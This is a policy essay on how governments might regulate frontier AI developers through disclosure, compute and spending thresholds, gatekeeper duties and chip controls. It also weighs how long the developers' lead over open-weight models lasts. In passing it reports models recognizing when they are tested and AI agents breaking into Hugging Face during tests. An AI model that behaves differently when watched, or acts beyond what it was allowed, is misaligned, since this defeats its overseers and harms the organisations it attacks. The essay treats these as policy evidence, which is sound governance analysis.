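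If a model can recognize when it is being tested, its developer may not know how it behaves the rest of the time, and a law can't make a company disclose what it doesn't know. In that respect, test recognition weakens the argument for placing obligations on developers because they know things about their models that nobody else does. But it also makes a test score much less useful than the records behind it, so a law that required developers to disclose only scores could leave a regulator as falsely reassured as the developer.

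### What outsiders know, and what disclosure can damage

Developers also don't know much about what happens after release. A hospital knows whether its doctors follow a model's advice and what happens to the patients, while the developer may see only a question about a dose and the model's answer. If the model is open-weight, the developer doesn't see even that exchange. In the Hugging Face breach, the victim knew about the intrusion, but the developer had the records showing who had broken in.

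The developer has only some of the information needed to judge the risk. Its records are essential for some questions but nearly useless for others, such as whether a diagnostic tool works in a particular clinic. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* therefore recommends a system for reporting harm that occurs after release, alongside disclosure by developers. Reports from deployers and victims could also help the developer, which might otherwise never hear about a fault that appears in only one kind of product.

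Another objection is that disclosure can itself do harm. A detailed account of the tests in which a model's safeguards failed would help anyone trying to defeat them. Publishing a new training method would let rivals copy it for free, which reduces the reward for inventing one and may speed up the development of more dangerous models. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for its redactions in November. The company may well be right, but the redactions also protect its lead over competitors, and outsiders can't tell which purpose mattered more.

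Secrecy about safety methods also does harm. Cotra observes that competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private, so companies learn about one another's safety work mostly from what they publish. If a company finds a better way to monitor its agents and keeps it secret, other companies' agents will be less well monitored than they could be.

These objections mainly concern who should receive the information. A company whose systems a model has attacked needs to know what the model took, not how the model was trained. A bank needs to know about failures in the kind of work it plans to give the model. Developers could share most of the sensitive material in confidence with a government or evaluators, while the public gets the conclusions and as much of the evidence as is safe to publish. But a government office that held every developer's secrets would be an obvious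 target for spies, and it would need staff who could understand them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Trust but Verify* that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise.

A regulator can't ask for a record it doesn't know exists. OpenAI's staff, for example, knew about the German wiki episode before the public did. *The California Report* recommends protecting whistleblowers, which would let employees tell a regulator what to ask for. Such protection would burden companies very little and expose far less sensitive material than a general duty to publish.

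## Why there are few frontier developers and how a law singles them out

Reading a developer's records and testing its models takes skilled people, and governments employ few of them. Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. Putting the same number of evaluators in each of five frontier developers would take 30 people, compared with 108,000 for the 18,000 organisations that used Microsoft's OpenAI service at the end of 2023. The chokepoint argument starts from this difference. If the most powerful models all come from a few companies, a government can reach everyone who uses those models by supervising the companies.

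### When a gatekeeper can help

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman worked out when this kind of strategy makes sense. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, considered private parties who can disrupt other people's misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. An accountant who won't sign false accounts is a typical example, because the company may be unable to sell its shares without the signature. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions for making gatekeepers responsible:

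- Practicable penalties cannot deter some serious misconduct.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to stop it.
- The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
- Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent people who deal with the gatekeeper. Having few gatekeepers helps, though it is not one of the four conditions. Wrongdoers have fewer alternatives when one gatekeeper turns them away, and a government has fewer to check.

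For the worst harms, frontier developers meet the condition that penalties on wrongdoers don't deter enough, because the threat of prison does little to stop a hostile state or a terrorist who expects to die.

Developers have mixed incentives to prevent misuse. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher 2026) explains why auditors often behave well without much compulsion: they have many clients, and helping one commit fraud would risk a reputation worth far more than that client's fee. A developer likewise earns almost nothing from one criminal's subscription. But reputation is a weak incentive when outsiders can't see that a gatekeeper has failed, and after an attack nobody may find out which model the attacker used. Langenbucher uses "gatekeeper" for the auditors and certifiers who check AI companies, and would regulate their independence too.

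The argument is weakest on whether wrongdoers can go elsewhere. Zittrain gives the example of Grokster, a company whose software let people swap files. Copyright owners sued it and won in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but the ruling had no practical effect on the spread of such software, because newer programs often had no central service to shut down. Open-weight models pose the same problem. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, in October 2026 the best open-weight model at hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. A criminal whom Anthropic turns away can download it. Closed developers therefore control access to only about the last half-year of progress in hacking. Defenders can use that time to repair software, but the delay is a much weaker barrier than an accountant's refusal to sign.

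Wrongdoers can also try another company's hosted model. The United Nations University reports that in March 2026 Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek were within 25 points of one another on the Arena Leaderboard, where people choose between two models' answers. Under the usual scoring formula, a 25-point gap means people would prefer the higher-scoring model's answer only about 54 per cent of the time. The leaderboard measures general appeal, not dangerous capabilities, but the small gap suggests that a duty on one developer would achieve little unless its rivals had it too. Two of the six companies are Chinese, so even a law that covered every American developer would leave alternatives.

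How easily a developer can detect misconduct depends on the misconduct and on how it releases the model. Kraakman distinguished three kinds of gatekeeper. Bouncers turn people away on simple grounds, chaperones watch a client closely over time, and whistleblowers alert the authorities. The developer of a hosted model can act as all three by vetting customers, monitoring their requests and reporting suspicious ones, but the developer of an open-weight model can act as a gatekeeper only when it decides whether to publish. OpenAI's monitors catch dangerous biology requests more reliably than dangerous hacking requests, so the condition that misconduct be easy to detect is better met for biological weapons. Honest users whose requests get blocked correspond to the innocent people in Kraakman's theory.

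The theory doesn't cover everything frontier developers might be held responsible for. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the agents were its own, so OpenAI was not failing to stop a customer's misconduct. Ordinary regulation of a dangerous activity fits that case better. Such regulation is still easier when there are few developers, and it doesn't matter here that criminals can use other models.

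### What keeps the number small

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, as the developers with the most computing power. The estimates cover only American companies so far, but Epoch AI also counts the leading Chinese developers as frontier developers because they build competitive models with less computing power. A reasonable count today is therefore five American companies and a handful of Chinese ones. Amazon and Microsoft are among the uncertain cases because their own frontier projects are hard to measure.

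According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, Anthropic probably had over 1 million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta own more, but they use many of their chips for cloud customers or for recommending posts and advertisements. Together, the five companies probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power.

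The world has enough chips for more frontier developers, but it is hard to get hundreds of thousands of them at once, in data centres with enough electricity, while other buyers are competing for them. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. Anthropic was so short of computing power that it agreed to rent one entire data centre and part of another from xAI, a competitor. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025.

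The final training run is a small part of the expense. According to a chart that Poleg maintains from Epoch AI's data, the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. Many large corporations could afford that, but a developer also has to pay for the experiments it uses to decide what to train. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs for models it released. Total spending has since grown greatly. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, including the cost of serving customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

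People who know how to run these experiments are also scarce. In a 2024 study of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of development costs. When Meta was trying to catch up in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers very large pay packages.

These barriers make it harder to catch up with the leading developers than to reproduce any particular ability their models have. A follower that learns which experiments worked can skip the failed ones and spend a fraction of the original cost, which is why people disagree about how long the number of frontier developers will stay small.

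OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so a law could also place requirements on those companies. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier regulation in 2023 for the think tanks CSET and CNAS, suggested requiring cloud companies to check the identity of very large customers. This could help a regulator find a frontier developer that had not identified itself.

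### Counting the computation

Even if everyone can name the leading developers today, a law needs a rule that will pick out next year's. Most legislators have chosen training computation. The usual estimate for a language model is

*training computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, including its weights. For each token, or fragment of text, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and the learning algorithm uses about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

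*6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP*

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so this model would be covered. It would have fallen well short of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. To reach that threshold with the same number of parameters, the developer would need to train the model on about 42 trillion tokens.

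The table sets this example beside estimates that Epoch AI had compiled by about mid-2025, some of them very rough.

| Model | Estimated training computation (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | Probably under 10²⁵ | Probably not | Probably not |
| Metabrain (Aramco) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Worked example | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
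| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Probably |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

This test is attractive mainly because a developer can apply it before training starts. A test of dangerous capabilities can't be run until there is a model to test, which is too late for duties that apply during training. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) adds that computation is easy to measure and verify, and that models trained with more of it tend to be more capable.

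A fixed compute threshold soon becomes outdated, however. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training the example model would cost $50 million, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million. If OpenAI had trained one model at that rate on all the chips it was using at the end of 2025, it could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in under two days. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had already found 33 models above the EU's threshold, from about a dozen developers. These included the oil company Aramco, which few people would consider a frontier AI developer.

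### What the count misses

More computation usually makes a model more capable, but a law is meant to address danger. LawAI points out that training computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. The link between computation and capability has weakened since 2024.

Small models can gain ability from large ones through distillation, and a count of the computation used to train the small model leaves out what was used to train the large one. Small models have also benefited from better training methods. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. The computation used to train o3-mini was probably below even the EU's threshold.

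Reasoning models add a different problem because they do better when they use more computation to answer. A model uses roughly a hundred times as much computation to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning as to write 1,000, but the computation used to train it stays the same. A threshold based on training computation would therefore miss the large gains in hacking ability that AISI got by letting models use more computation to answer.

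It is also getting harder to say what counts as training. Suppose the developer of the example model spent a further 7 × 10²⁵ operations having an older model write practice problems for it. Counting those operations would bring the total to 1.06 × 10²⁶ and put the model over California's threshold, but without them it would be far below. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about runs that fail and have to restart, and about models that keep learning after release. States might answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Developers would also have a reason to choose whichever way of counting kept them under the threshold. Toner and Fist compare this to bank customers who split up large payments because American banks must report transactions above $10,000.

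These are good reasons not to rely on training computation alone, but legislators can address some of them. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below 10²⁵ FLOP, based on criteria such as its test results and number of users, and can also change the threshold. An early version of SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. The final version dropped that test and added a requirement that the training computation cost over $100 million, so that the bill would not come to cover cheap models as chips improved. A legislature could use both the performance test, to avoid missing dangerous models, and the cost test, to avoid covering harmless ones.

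### Tests based on money

A law can also identify developers by what they earn or spend. A revenue test exempts small companies and uses figures that accountants already produce. But it could miss a well-funded laboratory that trained a frontier model and used it only internally, because the laboratory might have no revenue. Internal use is one of the main reasons for regulating developers. A revenue test also needs a second test beside it, because many companies with billions in revenue, such as supermarkets, don't train frontier models.

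Spending on AI research is a better test of which developers a law should cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. The law could cover, for example, any developer that spent over $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous year or plans to in the current one. OpenAI spent at least five times that amount on computing alone in 2024. The law would apply without anyone having to decide whether an update was a new model or whether practice problems counted as training. It could also cover activities that belong to no single model, such as protecting a secret training method. A company might try to avoid the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but banking law already treats companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such evasion to be obvious among so few firms.

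They concede that this approach may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to developers behind the frontier. Such a developer could perhaps publish a model that matches last year's best hacking ability while spending much less than $1 billion. A spending test is the better way to decide who must secure their systems, report incidents and admit auditors, because those duties concern the whole company. To require developers to test a model before publishing its weights, the law would also need a criterion based on what the model can do.

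## Whether frontier developers will stay few enough to regulate

A law that covered only developers spending over $1 billion a year on AI research would bind a handful of companies today. How much of the danger it would cover in five years depends on two predictions that people easily confuse: that few companies will lead the field at any moment, and that few will be able to build a model with a particular dangerous ability, such as taking over a company's network.

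The number of developers able to build models with dangerous capabilities is likely to keep growing, even if only a few are at the frontier at any time. A model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer when better models appear, so a regulator would have to watch every developer able to build one, not just those with the most advanced models. Similarly, only a few runners at any time can challenge the world record for the mile, but well over a thousand people have run a mile in under four minutes since Roger Bannister first did so in 1954.

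### Counting models to 2028

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025), researchers linked to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), forecast how many models would pass fixed compute thresholds and how many would use at least a tenth as much computation as the largest training run to date. They assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go to training released models. They divided that share among large and small training runs in the proportions they had found for 2017 to 2023.

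| Year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

These are median forecasts with wide ranges. Kumar and Manning's 90 per cent intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶.

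The number of models above fixed compute thresholds climbs every year, while the number near the frontier hardly changes, as one would expect if few companies lead and many follow. But the steady number near the frontier is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because the method assumes that the largest runs will keep taking about the same share of computation. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) varied that assumption, and its scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 56 new models near the largest run, with 11 if past trends continue.

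These figures count models, and one company can release several. The 33 models that Epoch AI had found by mid-2025 to be trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP came from about a dozen developers. At the same ratio, 165 models would come from about 60 developers. A regulator could still supervise 60 companies, though it could not place six evaluators inside each.

The forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP has held up well so far. Epoch AI's count of 33 models is about halfway between the 23 that Kumar and Manning's method gives for the end of 2024 and the 45 it gives for the end of 2025. The forecast for 10²⁶ is harder to check because developers now keep most of their figures secret. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reported a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish on 4 December 2026. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had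 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier. The true total may therefore be lower than the 24 models in the table.

A lower total would not be reassuring, because if Anthropic can advance the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, other companies will probably learn to do so too. The number of developers able to build a dangerous model could then grow faster than the number that cross any fixed compute threshold.

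### How an ability spreads

Better training methods let a developer reach the same level of capability with less computation. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of its very rough estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, compared with 150 for GPT-5. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for the 400-billion-parameter example, Moonshot's final training run would have cost about $8 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. One pair of models can't establish a trend, but it does show how cheaply a follower can sometimes match a model that led the field a few months earlier.

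Distillation lets a follower train its model on the leader's answers, which may include worked reasoning or long sequences of actions that would be expensive to produce independently. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, notes that distillation and other ways of shrinking models keep much of the larger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. The leader can look for customers who request suspiciously many answers, but a follower can spread its requests over many accounts. Outsiders also struggle to tell how much of a rival's progress came from copying rather than good engineering, since both produce the same test scores. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it helps a company catch up more than take the lead.

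Open-weight release spreads an ability furthest, because it reaches people who could never have trained a model of their own. The number of developers can therefore be a misleading guide to how widely an ability has spread. If twenty companies can each build a model that hacks well and nineteen keep theirs on their own servers, the twentieth can still make its model available to everyone by releasing the weights. A thief who published stolen weights could have a similar effect with no delay.

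Finally, AISI's tests with larger token budgets suggest that users can make up for a weaker model by running it for longer. An attacker with more money to spend may therefore get frontier-level results from a model that trails the frontier in a standard test, at least on tasks where the model can check its own work.

### How fast the cost falls

Suppose that a dangerous ability costs $1 billion to reach today, and that the cost falls by the same factor every year. The wait until it reaches some lower figure is

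*years = log(cost today ÷ lower cost) ÷ log(yearly factor)*

A fall from $1 billion to $10 million is a hundredfold drop. It would take about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3) if the cost falls threefold a year, or about 1.8 years (log 100 ÷ log 13) if it falls thirteenfold.

| Yearly fall | Time to $100 million | Time to $10 million | Time to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
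| Thirteenfold | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |

If the ability cost $1 billion, only governments and very large companies could afford it, but at $10 million, thousands of firms and perhaps some criminal groups could too.

The thirteenfold rate comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of Epoch AI's research. They measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fall fastest when an ability is new, by about 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

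But Roodman and Bye measured the cost of running a model, and the cost of training one may fall at a different rate. Training cost limits who can create an ability, while running cost limits how much people can do with a model they already have. The two can even move in opposite directions, because training a small model on far more data than usual makes training more expensive but every later answer cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that recent models had 20 times as much training data per parameter as a well-known 2022 formula for using a training budget efficiently would suggest. The thirteenfold row in the table therefore rests on the assumption that training becomes cheaper as fast as running has.

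Economists don't agree about running costs either. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected over 21,000 posted prices and found that they roughly halved each year after adjusting for quality. At that rate, a hundredfold fall would take more than six years. The cost of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of yearly declines that range from about threefold on one mathematics competition to a thousandfold for token prices at some levels of performance.

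Zhu's index tracks what sellers charge across the whole market, whereas Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest model that could reach one fixed score. Someone who wants a single dangerous ability will also look for the cheapest model that has it, so Roodman and Bye's figure seems the better guide for short tasks. For a network attack that takes tens of millions of tokens, Zhu's cost per task may be closer to what the attacker pays.

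### How far behind the open-weight models are

The delay before someone publishes a comparable open-weight model is a more direct measure of how long a chokepoint lasts. Epoch AI put the average delay in general capability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Its October 2026 estimate for hacking is six to seven months. AISI had found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

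The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can practise on public questions, or train on them by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Since then, open-weight models have kept up with a fast-moving frontier but haven't steadily narrowed the gap.

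A model that trails the frontier by half a year can still be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a controlled test of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Firefox's security fixes become public before the updated browser reaches users, and anyone who studies a fix can work out which flaw it repairs. GLM-5.3 did this for six versions of Firefox and built working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for about $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Firefox has over 200 million users.

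The best open-weight models have also become useful for ordinary work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business. Many of these models need a data centre, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. Once a model runs on such a chip, its user doesn't need a cloud company's cooperation, and a government would have no practical way to withdraw the capability.

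### What keeps the leaders ahead

Staying at the frontier is becoming more expensive, even as older abilities become cheaper. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that the hardware for the largest training run would cost about $200 billion in 2030 if past trends continued. In its conservative scenario, in which investment stalls after companies finish the data centres already under construction, the hardware would still cost $30 billion.

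Chip supply favours the same companies. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If Anthropic's spending grows fourfold a year, faster than this supply, smaller buyers may get a shrinking share.

Export controls widen the gap in AI computing power between countries. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own chips, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. However, some chips still get past the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

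Leading developers also hold back some of their strongest models, so their lead is longer than the published lags, which compare only released models. If Anthropic used a model internally for three months before release, and an open-weight model matched it seven months after release, Anthropic would have led by ten months. Holding a model back also prevents rivals from distilling it, because they can't query it. The leading companies may also be the first to benefit from AI that does AI research. McCandlish expects such research to speed up progress even if training runs do not grow much, though the methods it discovers could eventually help followers too.

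Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, adds that open-weight models are less of a threat than they appear, because leading developers also keep making any given level of performance cheaper. That is a good reason to expect those developers to keep their customers, but it is less relevant to misuse, because a criminal may be willing to pay more for a model that nobody monitors.

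### Lasting, failing or temporary

The case that the chokepoint will last rests on these costs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that governments could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Belfield calculated that by 2030 the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. It would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of electricity, enough for a city of a million people. No start-up or university could pay for that. The chip supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, whereas each export-controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59.

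Belfield conceded that the plan would lose much of its appeal if developers found significantly better algorithms or ways to spread training across many sites. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that better algorithms have already weakened the link between computation and capability. Belfield may still be right that few companies will lead, since the leaders can combine better algorithms with the most chips. But that would not stop other developers from matching what the leaders could do a year earlier.

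Maldonado thinks the compute threshold used in law is already failing. Governments chose 10²⁶ FLOP when no model on the market had crossed it, but Epoch AI projects that over 200 notable models will exceed it by 2030. The threshold will therefore burden many harmless models while missing efficient ones that may be dangerous. Maldonado proposes that Congress direct a federal centre to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly, so that the strictest rules continue to cover only a relatively small number of models.

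It may be impossible to keep the list of regulated models short and still base it on danger. If the definition names a fixed ability, such as breaking into a defended network, more models will meet it every year. If officials raise the bar to keep the list short, they will drop models that are as dangerous as when they were first listed. They can safely raise it only when somebody has made the older ability less harmful, for instance by repairing the vulnerable software.

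According to IT之家, McCandlish said that Anthropic has instead recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers since June. He said this might affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes its training is unusually efficient. The change would bring more Claude models under the law. It would still not cover Kimi K2.5, nor would it cover DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7, which Epoch AI estimates were each trained with little more than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

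The evidence best supports the view that the chokepoint allows a limited time to build defences. The delay of several months has lasted through nearly two years of fast progress, so it seems real, but nothing suggests that it will grow into years. Each new ability brings its own delay, so a government that wasted its head start on this year's hacking skills could still use the one on next year's biology skills, if it learns about them early.

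### Using a lead of several months

Several months is a short time for most defensive work. Nearly seven months after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic knew of fixes for only about 12 per cent of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers. An open-weight model typically takes about that long to catch up with frontier models in hacking.

The weaknesses in internet cryptography present a similar problem. Anthropic and OpenAI may take up to about seven months from their announcement to finish moving to newer standards. If followers reproduced this mathematical ability as quickly as they have reproduced hacking ability, even two of the world's best-resourced technology companies would finish with little time to spare. Hospitals and small banks would probably take longer. Mathematical discovery may spread more slowly than hacking, especially while the companies keep their methods secret.

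Governments can lengthen the useful part of the lead by starting to prepare earlier. If developers had to report a dangerous capability when they first found it in an internal model, defenders would also have the months before release to prepare. Officials could also use results from frontier models to plan ahead. When a hosted model first takes over a test network from start to finish, they can plan for a freely downloadable one to do so perhaps six months later.

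Money matters as much as warning. A government could pay engineers to help overstretched maintainers, starting with the software that hospitals, banks and power companies depend on. The Firefox test also shows that a fix doesn't protect users until they install it. Before then, a published fix can point attackers to the flaw, so delivering updates faster may prevent more harm than finding another thousand flaws.

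Biological defences generally take longer. Companies that make DNA to order can tighten their checks on customers within months, but new vaccines and better ventilation in public buildings take years. A government will probably be too late if it starts work on vaccines and ventilation only once a frontier model has the dangerous ability.

Some duties on developers also slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. Strong security delays theft, and monitoring for mass requests makes distillation harder. Testing before an open-weight release can keep a developer from publishing a dangerous capability by mistake. None of these measures would stop a determined follower forever, but extending a six-month lead to nine months would give defenders 50% more time.

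### Developers beyond the law's reach

The best open-weight hacking model, GLM-5.3, comes from a Chinese company, so an American or European law could cover every domestic developer and still leave the model available to anyone with an internet connection. Kumar and Manning point out that neither the EU nor the United States would apply its rules to a model that a company trained and offered only in another country. A government can regulate domestic firms that host or sell a foreign model, which would discourage legitimate businesses from using a dangerous one, but it can do little about a criminal who downloads a copy.

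Belfield proposes enforcing regulation through access to advanced chips. Domestically, a company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough of them for a frontier training run, and cloud companies would report very large computing jobs for foreign customers. Other countries could import the chips only if an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, had certified their regulation of frontier AI. China has some reason to care about access, since Stewart reports that it is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply.

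Chip controls are much better at hindering the largest training runs than at preventing the imitation of last year's models. At the speed assumed above, a run the size of Kimi K2.5's takes about four million chip-hours, or roughly 5,600 H100s for a month. If the smuggled chips cost $30,000 each, $3 billion would have bought 100,000 of them, enough to finish such a run in under two days. Running experiments and serving paying customers take far more computing power than the final training run, so the controls probably do slow Chinese developers down. But they can't permanently keep a country from developing a capability that takes a few thousand chips. A ban on foreign chips also hurts China less as it relies more on Huawei's.

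An agreement between governments would avoid some of these limits, since China's government also has reason to fear pathogens and attacks on its power grid. Belfield acknowledges that the proposed institutions may take years or decades to build, which is much longer than a lead of several months will last.

Foreign competition weakens a duty to refuse dangerous requests much more than a duty to contain models during tests, because the danger there comes from the developer's own model. A duty to report new capabilities also remains useful as long as American companies develop them first.

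## What it costs to regulate through a few large companies

On the evening of 12 June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for every customer. The government could do this quickly because one company controlled every copy. Having a few companies control the models makes supervision easier, but it also gives officials a say in which models everyone else may use. An older worry is that the rules will protect the few supervised companies from new competitors.

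### How rules can protect the companies they bind

Some costs of complying with a law are about the same for companies of any size. Every developer needs people to read the law, write the safety documents and run the tests. If this work cost $10 million a year, to use an invented figure, it would take up a quarter of the budget of a startup that spends $40 million a year. At its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend $10 million on computing and infrastructure in a little over two hours.

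The real costs are harder to estimate. Perault, who warned that startups can't afford the lawyers, gives no figures, but the leading companies' own safety work provides a rough idea. OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks would have cost about $1.4 million at the rental price assumed earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch. A law requiring such work would add little to the costs of companies that already do it, but a startup that had planned to skip it would have to pay for all of it.

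Large companies also help write the rules, partly because they know the technology best. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Anthropic's response to the June order shows how hard it can be to tell capture from expertise. The company began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and it hopes the scale will help form the basis of rules for the whole industry. One criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools can do, which is a sensible test of marginal risk but also the defence Anthropic had just used for its own model. A startup with a different view of jailbreaks would have to persuade some of the largest companies in the world.

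In the last step, regulation keeps rivals out. A licensing law does this most directly, because a newcomer needs permission to build or sell a competing model, and the officials who grant it may depend on the existing companies for advice.

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that regulating through a few companies could give insiders a dangerous advantage over everyone else, in addition to affecting prices and market share. Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, was responding to the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, and noted that many of its authors had connections to OpenAI and Google. He reasons that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. A law that demands this guarantee would therefore keep the full model inside a few companies,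 whose staff could retrain it, study its workings and use it to build a better one, while everyone else got a restricted service. Howard thinks the rules are unnecessary if AI turns out to be only moderately powerful. If it turns out to be extremely powerful, he expects the gap between insiders and everyone else to become dangerous, and people to steal models or seek positions in the companies and government offices that control them.

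This argument is serious, but it is strongest against a law that demands a guarantee of safety. Requirements to test a model, guard its weights or report an accident don't confine the public to a restricted service. The break-ins during tests in 2026 also make it hard to accept Howard's other claim, that developing a model can't be harmful, since a model does nothing until someone uses it.

Howard's fear about insiders has held up better, as the cryptography findings at Anthropic and OpenAI show. But insiders gained that advantage without the licensing law Howard warned about, which suggests the main reply to the objection.

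### Concentration without regulation

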